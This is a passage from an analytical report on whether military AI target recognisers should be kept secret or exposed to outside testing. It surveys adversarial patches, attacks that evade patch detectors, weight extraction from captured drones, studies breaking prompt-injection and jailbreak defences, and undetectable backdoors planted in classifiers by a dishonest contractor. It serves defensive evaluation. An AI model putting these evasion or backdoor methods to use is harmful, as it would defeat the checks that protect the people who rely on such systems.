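| YOLO-v2, which the attackers could study | 40–69% | 90% |
| Faster R-CNN, which has a different design | 20–30% | Conflicting figures |
| YOLO-v8n (2023) | 2–17% | 36% |
| YOLO-v10n (2024) | 2–14% | 33% |
| YOLO-v12n (2025) | 2–7% | 8% |

Part of each figure comes from just covering the person. Plain white, gray or random patches defeated YOLO-v2 in 13–17% of cases and Faster R-CNN in about 6%.

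The earlier patches were roughly half as successful against Faster R-CNN as against YOLO-v2, and they had little effect on the newest detectors. But the new patch hid about a third of people from two of those newest detectors. A programme that tested its detectors with the earlier patches would therefore have overestimated its protection against a more skilful attacker.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) provide evidence that some recent detectors may have resisted these patches because the attackers lacked their weights, rather than because the detectors are stronger. They built a separate patch for each of 11 models, with full access to its weights, and added the patches to pictures digitally. To exclude failures caused by covering the person, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain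 gray patch. The attacks succeeded in 9% to 78% of those pictures, depending on the model.

Some of the test pictures showed people in shirts that earlier researchers had designed to fool older detectors. The shirts had no noticeable effect, and every model found at least 95% of the wearers. When Liang and colleagues added their own patches to these pictures, two recent YOLO detectors failed on all of them, while two other models failed on only 2.5%.

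Full access therefore made a very large difference against some models and hardly any against others. But the comparison overstates the value of the weights, because the shirts were real cloth and the new patches were perfect digital images.

Printing can greatly weaken an attack even when the attacker has studied the model. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut the average confidence of one detector, YOLOv3, from 0.96 to 0.55, but printed patches in a real scene cut it only to 0.88. For a second detector, Faster R-CNN, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 digitally and to 0.93 in the real scene. The patches lost about three quarters or more of their effect on both detectors when they were printed and placed in a real scene.

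The experiment closest to the case of a reconnaissance drone used a detector that finds cars from above. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) had access to the detector's weights and designed printed patterns to hide a car from it. The pattern that worked best outdoors cut the detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The placement that worked best in computer tests was not the best one outdoors.

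Transfer attacks have done better in other experiments. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), attacks on traffic-sign classifiers worked almost every time when researchers knew the weights and up to 74% of the time when they did not, though most did poorly against one unusual network. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches developed using two detectors also seriously weakened other detectors.

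Attacks designed for one type of network may also work on a completely different type. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for older networks fooled newer ones in 40% to almost 100% of digital tests. The researchers did not compare their patches with random patterns, so some patches may have worked simply by covering part of the picture.

Not knowing the weights can thus make an attack anywhere from slightly less effective to almost completely ineffective. A programme can't look up the figure for its own recogniser, so it has to measure it.

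### Closed traffic-sign systems

The AI systems in commercial cars are closed, but anyone can buy a car and test it by driving past a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on such a system. The attack used altered speed-limit signs and required no knowledge of how the car's recogniser worked.

A larger set of tests, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, had less alarming results. Researchers tried published attacks on several commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one product, but not reliably against others. Overall success was much lower than the researchers had expected from the academic literature.

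A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, whereas academic tests usually measure whether the network recognises the sign in each picture. A car with such a system can keep displaying a stop sign after its camera no longer detects it, so an attacker has to hide the sign from the start and keep it hidden.

Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 90% of pictures, and the car takes 30 pictures as it approaches. If the pictures are independent and the car needs to recognize the sign only once, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The true chance is probably higher because pictures from the same approach resemble each other. Still, an attack that looks very strong in a laboratory could usually fail on the road.

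Memory also makes the car easier to fool with a fake sign. If the sign fools the network in only 10% of pictures, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 pictures, and the car may then remember a sign that does not exist. A similar memory in a drone would make it harder to hide a tank from the drone but easier to fool it with a decoy.

The researchers proposed new measures of success that account for memory and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. Some of their results contradicted published claims. But they could not repeat the tests with access to the products' weights, so it is unclear how much of the low success rate was due to memory and how much to secrecy.

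Memory works as a defence even when attackers know about it. They now know that many cars have it, but they still have to hide a sign in nearly every picture the car takes. In this respect, it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle better than a defence that fails once someone describes it.

Other parts of a system can also defeat an attack on its neural network. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but failed to change how the whole driving system behaved. The same could be true of a drone that combines its camera with radar, although a drone with only a camera and a small computer would have less to compensate for the network's errors.

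### Which secrets are worth the most

Keeping the weights secret protects a model less if the developer made them by slightly adjusting a public model. Developers often start with a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained to extract features from images. They may retrain all of it for their own task or only add and train a few final layers.

Arakelyan and colleagues studied which facts about how a model is trained from a public backbone help an attacker. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, varying the training pictures, the number of final layers and whether they retrained the whole network. They then built attacks on one classifier and tried them on others from the same backbone, for about 20,000 comparisons.

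Attackers lost the most by not knowing whether the developer had retrained the whole network, less by not knowing which training pictures the developer had used, and least by not knowing the number of final layers. Transfer attacks worked almost as well as white-box attacks when developers had trained only the final layers, but were much weaker when developers had retrained the whole network.

In a separate test with one backbone, the researchers compared two attackers. One had only the public backbone, while the other knew everything about how the developer had trained the target but did not have its weights. The attacker with only the backbone did at least as well on average. So if a contractor adds a final layer to a public network and classifies the resulting weights, the most important secret may be the network's name, which a sales brochure could reveal.

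These results come from digital changes to ordinary photographs, such as pictures of pets and flowers. Arakelyan and colleagues also say that their backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack, but they allowed the black-box attacker only ten queries per picture, far fewer than the 1,000 to 100,000 they describe as usual. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what an enemy could do with a captured drone.

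Hiding the training data and sensor settings can lead an attacker to train on the wrong kind of image. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), patches trained on low-resolution images usually work poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. An enemy who learns the camera's resolution can train patches at that resolution instead. The resolution is easy to keep secret at first, but anyone who recovers the camera can probably work it out.

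Fusion rules determine how a system combines information from different sensors or moments. Huang and colleagues tested patches on Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines successive images from several cameras. Without a patch, it failed 36.0% of the time by their measure. Two earlier patches barely changed that rate (36.2%), but their new patch, designed to work steadily over time, raised it to 65.8%. A tester who used only those two earlier patches might have concluded that fusion protected the detector.

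An enemy who does not know the fusion rules may waste effort on the wrong sensor. But the idea of combining pictures over time is public, so a competent enemy would expect it. Only the details, such as how many sensors must agree before the drone reports a tank, are likely to surprise anyone.

Keeping the existence of a particular check secret can be more valuable, though the secret often doesn't last long. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a check that compares models doing related jobs, such as drawing boxes around objects and tracing their outlines. An attack on one model may also affect the other, but differently, and the disagreement can reveal it. An enemy who doesn't know about the second model has no reason to keep the two consistent.

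Once attackers know about a check, they can design for it. Huang and colleagues ran 525 real pictures for each patch through NapGuard, a program that looks for such patterns. It flagged two of the earlier patches in 378 and 352 pictures, but flagged the researchers' own patch, designed to avoid the sharp edges such programs look for, in only one. NapGuard also missed some other patches almost every time, so secrecy alone would not have made it reliable. *FlyTrap* (2025) likewise describes a physical attack, adapted to get past consistency checks, on drones that follow a target by camera.

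*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found the same problem in a broader comparison, which tested 11 defences using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 pictures. Attackers who adapted to a defence could often get past it, though defences that relied on complex or random models held up relatively well. Randomness may be the nearest thing a recogniser has to a cipher's key, since an enemy can know the method without knowing which random choice the drone will make next. But it protects much less than a key does, because an attacker can look for a pattern that works for most of the choices.

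### How long the secrets last

A system that an army fields by the thousands tends to lose its secrets sooner. The enemy can capture hardware, steal files from any of the many offices that hold them, buy the same commercial components, and probe the system on every flight.

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly hardware becomes public. In *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, Hubina (2025) reported that the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for and select targets, used a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Later that month, in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, Khrystoforov (2025) reported that specialists had found the same module and an infrared camera in a Shahed drone that Ukraine had just shot down. According to TechRadar, another Russian drone, the Molniya, had the same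 onboard setup as the V2U. Anyone who learned to read data from one of these computers might be able to use much of the same method on the others.

The Ukrainian disclosures list parts but do not show that anyone recovered the drones' neural networks. If Ukraine had recovered them, it would have good reason not to say so. Laboratory research suggests that physical access can reveal a lot about a network. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) found that electromagnetic signals from a Jetson Nano, a smaller computer in the same product family, leak information about a network's architecture. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reported that such processors can also leak weights.

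The number of drones lost matters even if each one is hard to read. Suppose an enemy has a 0.5% chance of extracting the model's weights from any drone it captures. An army that loses 20 drones this way has about a 90% chance of keeping the weights secret, but after 1,000 losses the chance is below 1%. Designers can make each drone harder to read, for example by encrypting its memory. They can also keep some secrets off the drone, such as a check that runs at the ground station, which would stay secret even if every drone were captured.

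Retraining a model does not necessarily protect it from an attacker who has obtained an earlier version. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested adversarial patches on an AI driving model whose weights and architecture differed from those of the attacker's copy, as they might after a software update. The patches worked about as well as they did when the attacker knew the weights, though both versions used the same kind of backbone. An enemy who captures a drone may therefore be well prepared to attack a later version, unless the developers change more than the weights.

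### Extra protection and false assurance

Secrecy is useful as one layer of protection because it makes attacks harder to carry out and less certain to work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier research that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular attack would transfer to an unseen model. A pattern with a 40% chance of working may be a fine research result, but it would give a commander little reason to risk driving a column of painted tanks across open ground.

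The effort an attack takes can also give the defenders time. If the enemy needs six months to build a good substitute and test patterns outdoors, the drone's developers have six months to find the same weakness and retrain the network. But the delay helps only if they look for the weakness themselves, with at least as much access as the enemy might eventually get.

Secrecy becomes dangerous when a programme tests its recogniser only against uninformed attackers and concludes that it is strong. In *PBCAT* (2025), researchers trained detectors to resist adversarial patches. Two attacks built on an ordinary version of one detector almost stopped working on the hardened version. The hardened detectors did less well against white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, so a tester who tried only attacks transferred from another model would have overestimated them.

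Poor scoring can hide failures too. When Liang and colleagues attacked a model called Qwen3-VL-2B, it always drew a box, but the box was in the wrong place in about 20% of the pictures. A tester who counted only missing boxes would have recorded no failures. An operator might find a misplaced box harder to notice than a missing one.

Testing at several levels of access, as DARPA plans to do in SABER, could also change which recogniser a programme buys. The figures below are invented.

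| Tanks missed under attack | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy does not have the weights | 5% | 15% |
| The enemy has the weights | 60% | 25% |

If *q* is the chance that the enemy has the weights, recogniser A misses (5 + 55*q*)% of tanks on average and recogniser B misses (15 + 10*q*)%. A misses fewer only if *q* is below about 22%. If *q* is 50%, A misses about 33% of tanks and B misses 20%.

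A programme that tested only against uninformed attackers would measure 5% and 15% and choose A. To choose correctly, it needs white-box results for both recognisers and a realistic estimate of *q*, which it should raise each time it loses a drone.

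## Do the flaws that are found get fixed?

Testers can show a programme how a well-informed enemy would defeat its drone, but the drone remains just as vulnerable until the developers fix the flaws. In the earlier example with invented numbers, publishing a design was better than keeping it secret only if the developers fixed more than about 95% of the known flaws in time. If the enemy already knew much of the design, the threshold was about 36%. In one test of a real weapon, the share of known flaws fixed was 5%.

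### One repair out of twenty

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review of tests that Defense Department teams ran between 2012 and 2017, describes a weapon in which the programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws reported by earlier testers. The next team used the same flaws to take control of the weapon. Programme officials said they had worked out a solution but hadn't put it in place, which they blamed on an error by the contractor. In a different test, the team exploited 10 flaws that previous assessments had identified.

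Nearly every major weapon programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could stop a mission. Many of these flaws were simple. Two testers needed one hour to get into a weapon's computers and one day to take full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, which the testers looked up online.

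The department's own teams found flaws like these with basic tools. The difficult part was getting somebody to fix them, so more testers would not have helped much.

GAO used the programme that had fixed one flaw as an example and did not name it, so outsiders can't tell how typical it was. Developers may also have fixed some of the other flaws before the weapons entered service. The department does not appear to publish the share of flaws fixed across all its weapons.

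### From a report to a changed weapon

Suppose a tester reports that the video decoder in the drone's ground station does not check the length of each frame. A programmer could add the missing check in an afternoon, but the drone programme also has to get the change into every ground station. The times below are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Engineers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | 15 |
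| Contract | The government orders the change from the company that owns the code | 45 |
| Repair | The company writes the patch and checks that it works | 10 |
| Retest | Testers run the whole system again, including the equipment it connects to | 75 |
| Recertification | An official accepts the remaining risk and authorises the new version | 15 |
| Installation | Crews load the new version on every ground station | 40 |

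The company spends only 10 of the 200 days in total on the patch. Several offices may need to see the report during that time. DTE&A, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, wants cyber test results to inform decisions about buying a weapon, authorising its use and planning later tests.

The long retest is justified because, as GAO pointed out, a faulty patch could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile, rather than merely inconvenient as it would be in an email system. Officials at one programme said they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons could receive new software only at particular places, and until they returned there they operated with flaws their owners knew about.

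Some weapons also get new software on a slow schedule. The Air Force updates the F-22 fighter every 12 to 18 months, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). If a repair had to wait for the next scheduled release, the average wait would be six to nine months, though the Air Force may send urgent patches separately. Retests can take even longer. The HH-60W rescue helicopter went through its main operational test in fiscal year 2022. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the Air Force had not tested its corrections to two of the problems, which involved the gun mount and the symbols that guide the crew's attention. Neither problem is a security flaw, but the retest of a security repair could be delayed in the same way.

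Replacing a flawed weapon is slower still. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department continues to struggle to deliver new technology quickly. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years, according to Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). (The headline mistakes the whole development time for the delay.)

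### The latest test results

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive an attack. It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable.

Six of the 12 systems passed, up from 30%, but 12 systems are too few to show that weapons have improved. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more would pass by chance about 12% of the time. The testers also could not test some networks and subsystems, and DOT&E did not count how many known flaws programmes had fixed. In an older annual report, DOT&E wrote that its red teams were finding military networks harder to break into in a growing number of cases, but that defences were not improving faster than adversaries' capabilities.

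Purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together, is a more encouraging development. A red team shows the defenders a flaw, the system's owners fix it almost immediately, and the two sides check that the fix works. DOT&E has supported such events at several military commands and reports excellent feedback. The method suits faults that local staff can correct, such as an insecure server setting, but is less useful when only a contractor can change the code.

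The office that checks repairs is also short-staffed. GAO reported on June 30, 2026, that staff cuts had limited DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its list, according to Legis1. DOT&E staff told GAO that they now cover more programmes, often outside their own fields. This raises the chance that weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO identified the risk but reported no confirmed case.

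### Flaws too secret to pass on

Classification can slow repairs as well as keep testers out. According to GAO, information about flaws in fielded weapons is usually classified Top Secret or higher. This makes sense, because a description of an unrepaired flaw is close to a set of instructions for attacking the weapon, but it also keeps the description from people who could use it for defence.

Officials who assessed flaws across the department told GAO that they were not allowed to share specific findings with other programmes. Staff on one programme could not find out about flaws in the many systems their weapon connected to. Experts said that designers who had not heard about earlier design flaws could repeat them in new weapons.

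Suppose five drone programmes use the same faulty software to decompress video. If one programme finds the flaw, classifies it and repairs only its own ground stations, the other four remain open to attack. An enemy that then finds the flaw in any of the five can use it against the other four. Publishing the flaw would warn all the programmes but also the enemy. Telling only the engineers at the other four would provide most of the protection at much lower risk. Much of the harm therefore comes from strict limits on sharing among people with clearances, and the department could reduce it without publishing anything.

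### Why retraining is not a patch

Fixing a weakness in a model also takes more retesting than fixing ordinary code, and better management cannot solve that problem. When a programmer adds the missing length check, almost all of the ground station's code stays the same, so testers can concentrate on the part that changed. But retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so testers have to repeat even the tests that the old version passed. If they test 20 vehicles at five distances, in four kinds of light and five kinds of weather, they have 2,000 combinations. With 50 pictures of each, they need 100,000 pictures, not counting any tests of attacks.

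Retraining against one attack may also leave the network open to another. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object in small pictures. They altered the pixels slightly, first with a quick attack that takes one step along the gradient and then with a stronger one that takes many small steps.

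| How they trained the network | Correct on normal pictures | Correct under the quick attack | Correct under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Pictures altered by the quick attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Pictures altered by the stronger attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network looked almost perfect when tested with only the quick attack, but it failed on every picture under the stronger one. A programme could make the same mistake if it retrained its recogniser on the painted pattern in a tester's report and then retested it only on that pattern.

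The third network resisted both attacks better than an ordinary one, but it made more than twice as many mistakes on normal pictures (12.7% against 4.8%). If an enemy could use the stronger attack on a share *p* of the pictures, the ordinary network would be wrong (4.8 + 91.7*p*)% of the time and the third network (12.7 + 41.5*p*)% of the time. The third network makes fewer mistakes only if *p* is above about 16%. A programme that expects few of its pictures to be attacked might therefore reasonably decline the repair, even though it works.

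Researchers have since reduced this drawback. By 2024 the best hardened networks on the same set of pictures were right about 94% of the time normally and about 74% of the time under attack. That is a large improvement, but attacks still succeed about one time in four, and the task is easier than finding a tank from the air.

### How published defences have fared

If open review improved defences against these attacks as it did ciphers, a programme could adopt a defence that had survived. Researchers have tested published defences several times by designing attacks tailored to each one.

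In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted. Seven of them worked partly by making the gradient hard to calculate. This made the networks seem strong because attacks that followed the gradient failed, but other ways of searching could still find inputs that the networks got wrong. The three researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly. The training method of Madry and colleagues, also among the nine, held up to the modest level they had claimed.

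Two years later, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke 13 more defences. Most of the inventors knew about the earlier failures and had tried to attack their own work, but not hard enough or with the wrong method. Tramèr's group picked the 13 partly to teach others how to design attacks, so breaking all of them does not mean that every published defence would fail.

The most recent test covered language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Armed forces use such models to sift intelligence, so an enemy might hide instructions in a document for a model to obey. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against such hidden instructions or against users who try to get forbidden answers. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their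 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The papers that introduced most of those defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Much of the gap came from how the inventors had tested. They often reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence. Two of the defences let through about 1% of the attacks in one such set, but more than 95% once Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks. Most inventors would have learned little from testing the same way for longer.

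Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, rather than how much computing it would take to break. An enemy who gets only one observation per drone flight would do worse. Cryptographers also assume a powerful attacker, but AES has withstood such attackers for decades, so a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing is not secure in the same sense.

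Open review has therefore been good at exposing weak AI defences but much worse at producing strong ones. This weakens the case for publishing a recogniser, since outsiders might break it without anybody knowing how to repair it. The same record is a stronger reason to let skilled attackers examine a defence before the programme relies on it. A few attackers can be enough, as Carlini took part in all three of these studies and Tramèr in two.

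### Defences with a proof

Some researchers have tried to escape this cycle with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture and takes the label that the network gives most often. If that label is far more common than any other, a small change to the original picture cannot alter the result.

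If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 90%, *R* is about 0.64. The program estimates *p* from a sample of votes, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of error.

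In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used this method to guarantee correct answers for 71% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, as long as the change to a picture was no larger than 0.5. They measured a change by squaring the difference in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Turning one pixel from black to white exceeds this limit. A guarantee like this covers faint alterations spread over a picture, but not a pattern painted on a roof.

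Other methods deal with patches directly. PatchCleanser, also published in 2022, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, covers different parts of a picture in turn, so that at least one cover hides the whole patch. It guaranteed the right label for 62% of ImageNet pictures against any square patch filling 2% of the picture. An ImageNet photograph usually has one large object, but a tank may be a speck in a drone's picture, and a cover big enough to hide the patch would then hide the tank too.

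Researchers may have raised these percentages since 2022. But even a perfect guarantee would cover only the kind of change it describes, and an enemy can choose another, such as adding mud, netting or a decoy.

### Working around a weakness

A programme can sometimes make a weakness harmless without removing it, by adding a second sensor, changing tactics or limiting where a drone may operate. The Navy took this approach with its missile submarines when it changed how crews raised periscopes.

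Suppose painted roofs make the drone's ordinary camera miss 60% of tanks, while a thermal camera misses only 10%. If the two fail independently and the drone reports a tank whenever either camera detects one, it misses only 6%. But false alarms from either camera also get through, so if the cameras wrongly report a tank in 2% and 3% of empty scenes, the drone does so in about 5%. If the drone reports a tank only when both cameras detect one, false alarms fall to 0.06%, but it misses 64% of the painted tanks. The first rule might suit a reconnaissance drone, because an analyst can discard the false alarms, but it would be dangerous on a drone that attacks whatever it recognises.

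Limiting how a drone is used can be cheaper than adding new sensors. A commander could require an analyst to check every vehicle near the front line that the drone labels as a bus. The checks take up the analyst's time, but they work against patterns that nobody has thought of yet, whereas retraining may help only with patterns in the training pictures.

Workarounds depend on users knowing about the weakness. Four days before the Scud attack on Dhahran in 1991, the Patriot project office warned crews that very long running times could make the system look for a missile in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours by the time of the attack, and restarting its computer would have cleared the error in about a minute. But the warning did not say how long was too long, because Army officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause the problem.

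A Pentagon official named McKeown told a conference in May 2025 that the department analyses weapons for cyber risk and issues the results, but that he doubted the commands understood what the flaws meant for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025). Secrecy makes this worse. GAO found that some operators lacked the clearances to learn about flaws in their own systems, and that some Navy ships had no facilities to receive or store highly classified information. If a crew cannot see a report that its recogniser fails at dusk, it may not know to avoid using it then.

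### AI systems that find and fix software flaws

AI may change both sides of this balance, since it can now find ordinary software flaws and write patches for them. DARPA held a two-year contest in which seven finalist teams built automatic systems to do both. In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of these and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

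In the final, the seven systems together found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, which is 80% of those they found. No single system did that well. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. The teams in the final submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. AI has improved a great deal since the final in August 2025.

The repair rates of 80% and one in twenty measure different things. DARPA counted a flaw as patched when a system produced a working repair. In the weapon test that GAO reviewed, 19 flaws counted as uncorrected because nobody had put a solution in place, although the programme said it had worked one out. In the invented schedule above, writing the patch in 45 minutes instead of 10 days would shorten the 200 days by about 5%. Larger savings would have to come from faster contracts, tests and installation.

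### Scrutiny without disclosure

AI tools that look for software flaws could let a classified programme get some of the benefits of outside review without publishing anything. In September 2026 Microsoft began offering selected government agencies and partners a preview of one such tool, MDASH, in its government cloud. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that groups of AI agents look for flaws in a program and check which ones an intruder could use. The Army is trying something similar with software it might buy, using AI to vet companies' code in an isolated environment, according to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026).

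An AI system on a classified network could read all the code in the drone's ground station, including obscure radio software that volunteers might find too boring to study. It would not leak its findings as long as the network stayed sealed. People with security clearances would still have to check its reports. The programme would also depend on one or a few models, which may all overlook the same flaw.

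This would do less for the neural network in the drone. Nasr and colleagues note that for years, simple programs that need little computing power have broken defences for image recognisers more reliably than people can. A military programme with white-box access can therefore already find more patterns that fool its recogniser than it can deal with, and it has no lasting repair.

### Reading closed code

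Enemies can also use software to find flaws. A soldier who captures a ground station gets the program in machine code, not the source code that the programmers wrote. Machine code is slow for people to read, but it is no longer much of an obstacle to software. In a 2016 DARPA contest, automatic systems found and patched flaws in programs without seeing any source code.

In Anderson's formula, this lowers λ, the factor by which hiding the source code slows an attacker down. If AI tools cut λ from 5 to 2, a programme with 2,000 hours of inside testing would gain from publishing once total testing passed 4,000 hours, instead of 10,000. The threshold falls because secrecy protects the programme less, not because the programme has become safer.

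Secrecy still protects code that an enemy cannot obtain. An AI system can't read a program that runs only on a server at home unless somebody steals a copy, so guarding the server may matter more than before. Hiding code that the army loads on thousands of drones is becoming less useful.

### A longer queue

If AI finds flaws faster than programmes can repair them, a smaller share of the known flaws gets fixed. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence command, told a conference on September 10, 2026, that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders don't yet know about or have learned of too recently to have a fix, had multiplied "by a factor of ten". *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), DefenseScoop's account of his talk, gives no starting date or data for the increase. Stanton was probably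 describing the number of flaws being found, since searching old code with AI does not add flaws to it.

Suppose a weapon programme can install 10 repairs a month and receives eight reports of real flaws a month, so it keeps up. If the reports rise tenfold to 80 a month, the programme fixes only one in eight of the reported flaws, and the backlog grows by 70 a month, reaching 840 after a year.

Fixing the most serious flaws first no longer works as well as it did. Stanton said that AI lets attackers chain together flaws that seem insignificant on their own. A hundred minor flaws make 4,950 possible pairs, so engineers can't easily tell which are safe to leave unfixed. They could instead start with the flaws that AI tools find fastest, assuming that an enemy with similar tools will also find those first.

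The queue may also shrink eventually. If a ground station has only a few dozen serious flaws, a burst of AI testing could find nearly all of them. If it has thousands, or if developers keep adding new code, testing may keep finding more indefinitely. The large number of current reports does not yet show which case is more common in weapons.

Stanton blamed the department as well as AI, saying it had postponed maintenance of its networks for three decades and could no longer put off patches and upgrades. But he warned against letting AI agents make changes that people don't understand, because one wrong setting could cut off the radio of a soldier under fire. He suggested that digital twins, simulated copies of a system, could help predict the effects of an agent's actions. Digital twins could also shorten the retest of a patch, the longest step in the invented schedule, if they were accurate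 enough to trust.

The Army hopes that AI can also block attacks while repairs are pending. Its Project Griffin is a pilot to build agents that watch its networks and respond to intruders. The Army wants a full record of every action, an "undo" function and a switch that stops the agents within seconds, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Wayne Sok, one of the project's managers, warned that agents with flaws of their own would give enemies another way in. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology would support the pilot, worth $2.6 million in total. Such agents might protect a ground station connected to the Army's network, but they could not protect a drone that has lost its radio link.

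## What arrangements lie between secrecy and publication?

A programme with a long repair queue still needs to know which flaws an enemy is likely to find first. Outsiders can help identify them without seeing the whole design, for example through bug bounties or cleared red teams. The table lists five more arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What outsiders see | What could leak | Flaws it can find |
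|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing | Government tests of face recognition software | The system's answers on hidden pictures | Error rates, and hints about the hidden pictures | Wrong answers on the kinds of picture in the test |
| Public stand-in | xView, a series of contests on satellite pictures | Public pictures, or a model that resembles the real one | Whatever the stand-in has in common with the real system | Weaknesses that both share |
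| Public tools, secret results | Free testing software that the Pentagon paid for | The tools | Little, though tampered code could get in | Known kinds of weakness |
| Delayed release | The Skipjack cipher | The full design of an old system | Weaknesses that newer versions inherited | Any kind, but perhaps too late |
| Protected reporting | NASA's confidential reports from pilots | Summaries, if officials publish them | A list of unrepaired flaws | Faults that staff notice at work |

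### Sealed testing

NIST, the standards institute that ran the AES contest, has tested face recognition software since 2000. To take part, a developer sends NIST a compiled program without the source code or the training data. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs the developer has never seen, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name.

These tests can find a weakness quickly. In 2020, when people began wearing masks against COVID-19, NIST drew masks digitally on millions of its photographs and reran 89 programs. The best programs failed to match about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of masked ones. Many otherwise competent programs failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. Later that year, NIST reported that some developers' newer versions did much better, and neither the testing nor the improvements required anyone to publish a design.

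A target recogniser could go through the same process. The contractor would give the compiled program to a test centre that holds pictures of tanks in snow, under netting and with painted roofs. Sealed tests can also include deliberate attacks. In 2023 NIST published results for 82 programs designed to detect attempts to fool a face recognition camera, for example with a mask or a printed photograph.

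If a recogniser labels all *n* test pictures correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 pictures of painted tanks. But this bound applies only to patterns chosen in the same way as those in the test, and an enemy will look for others.

The main objection to sealed testing is that it misses design errors. For example, GEA-1, the phone cipher with a 40-bit effective key, was weak because of how it loaded the key. A tester who only checked whether its output looked random would probably have passed it.

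Neural networks can have a similar problem. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest contractor could add a back door to any classifier. In an image classifier, the altered network checks whether some details of the picture form a valid digital signature, which only the contractor can produce. If they do, it gives the answer the contractor wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only submit pictures has no practical way of finding even one that the altered and original networks would classify differently.

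The objection is therefore correct, but seeing the design doesn't always reveal a back door. Goldwasser's group also built one that a white-box tester could not detect, for one simple way of training a network. A buyer who worries about a dishonest contractor would do better to supervise the training than to inspect the finished weights.

Sealed tests can also leak. A developer learns a little about the hidden pictures from each score, and one who could submit hundreds of versions might tune the program to the test. NIST has limited this by accepting a new version from each developer only every few months. Published results are a bigger risk for a weapon, so the test centre might publish only whether the recogniser passed and send the details to the programme.

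### Public stand-ins

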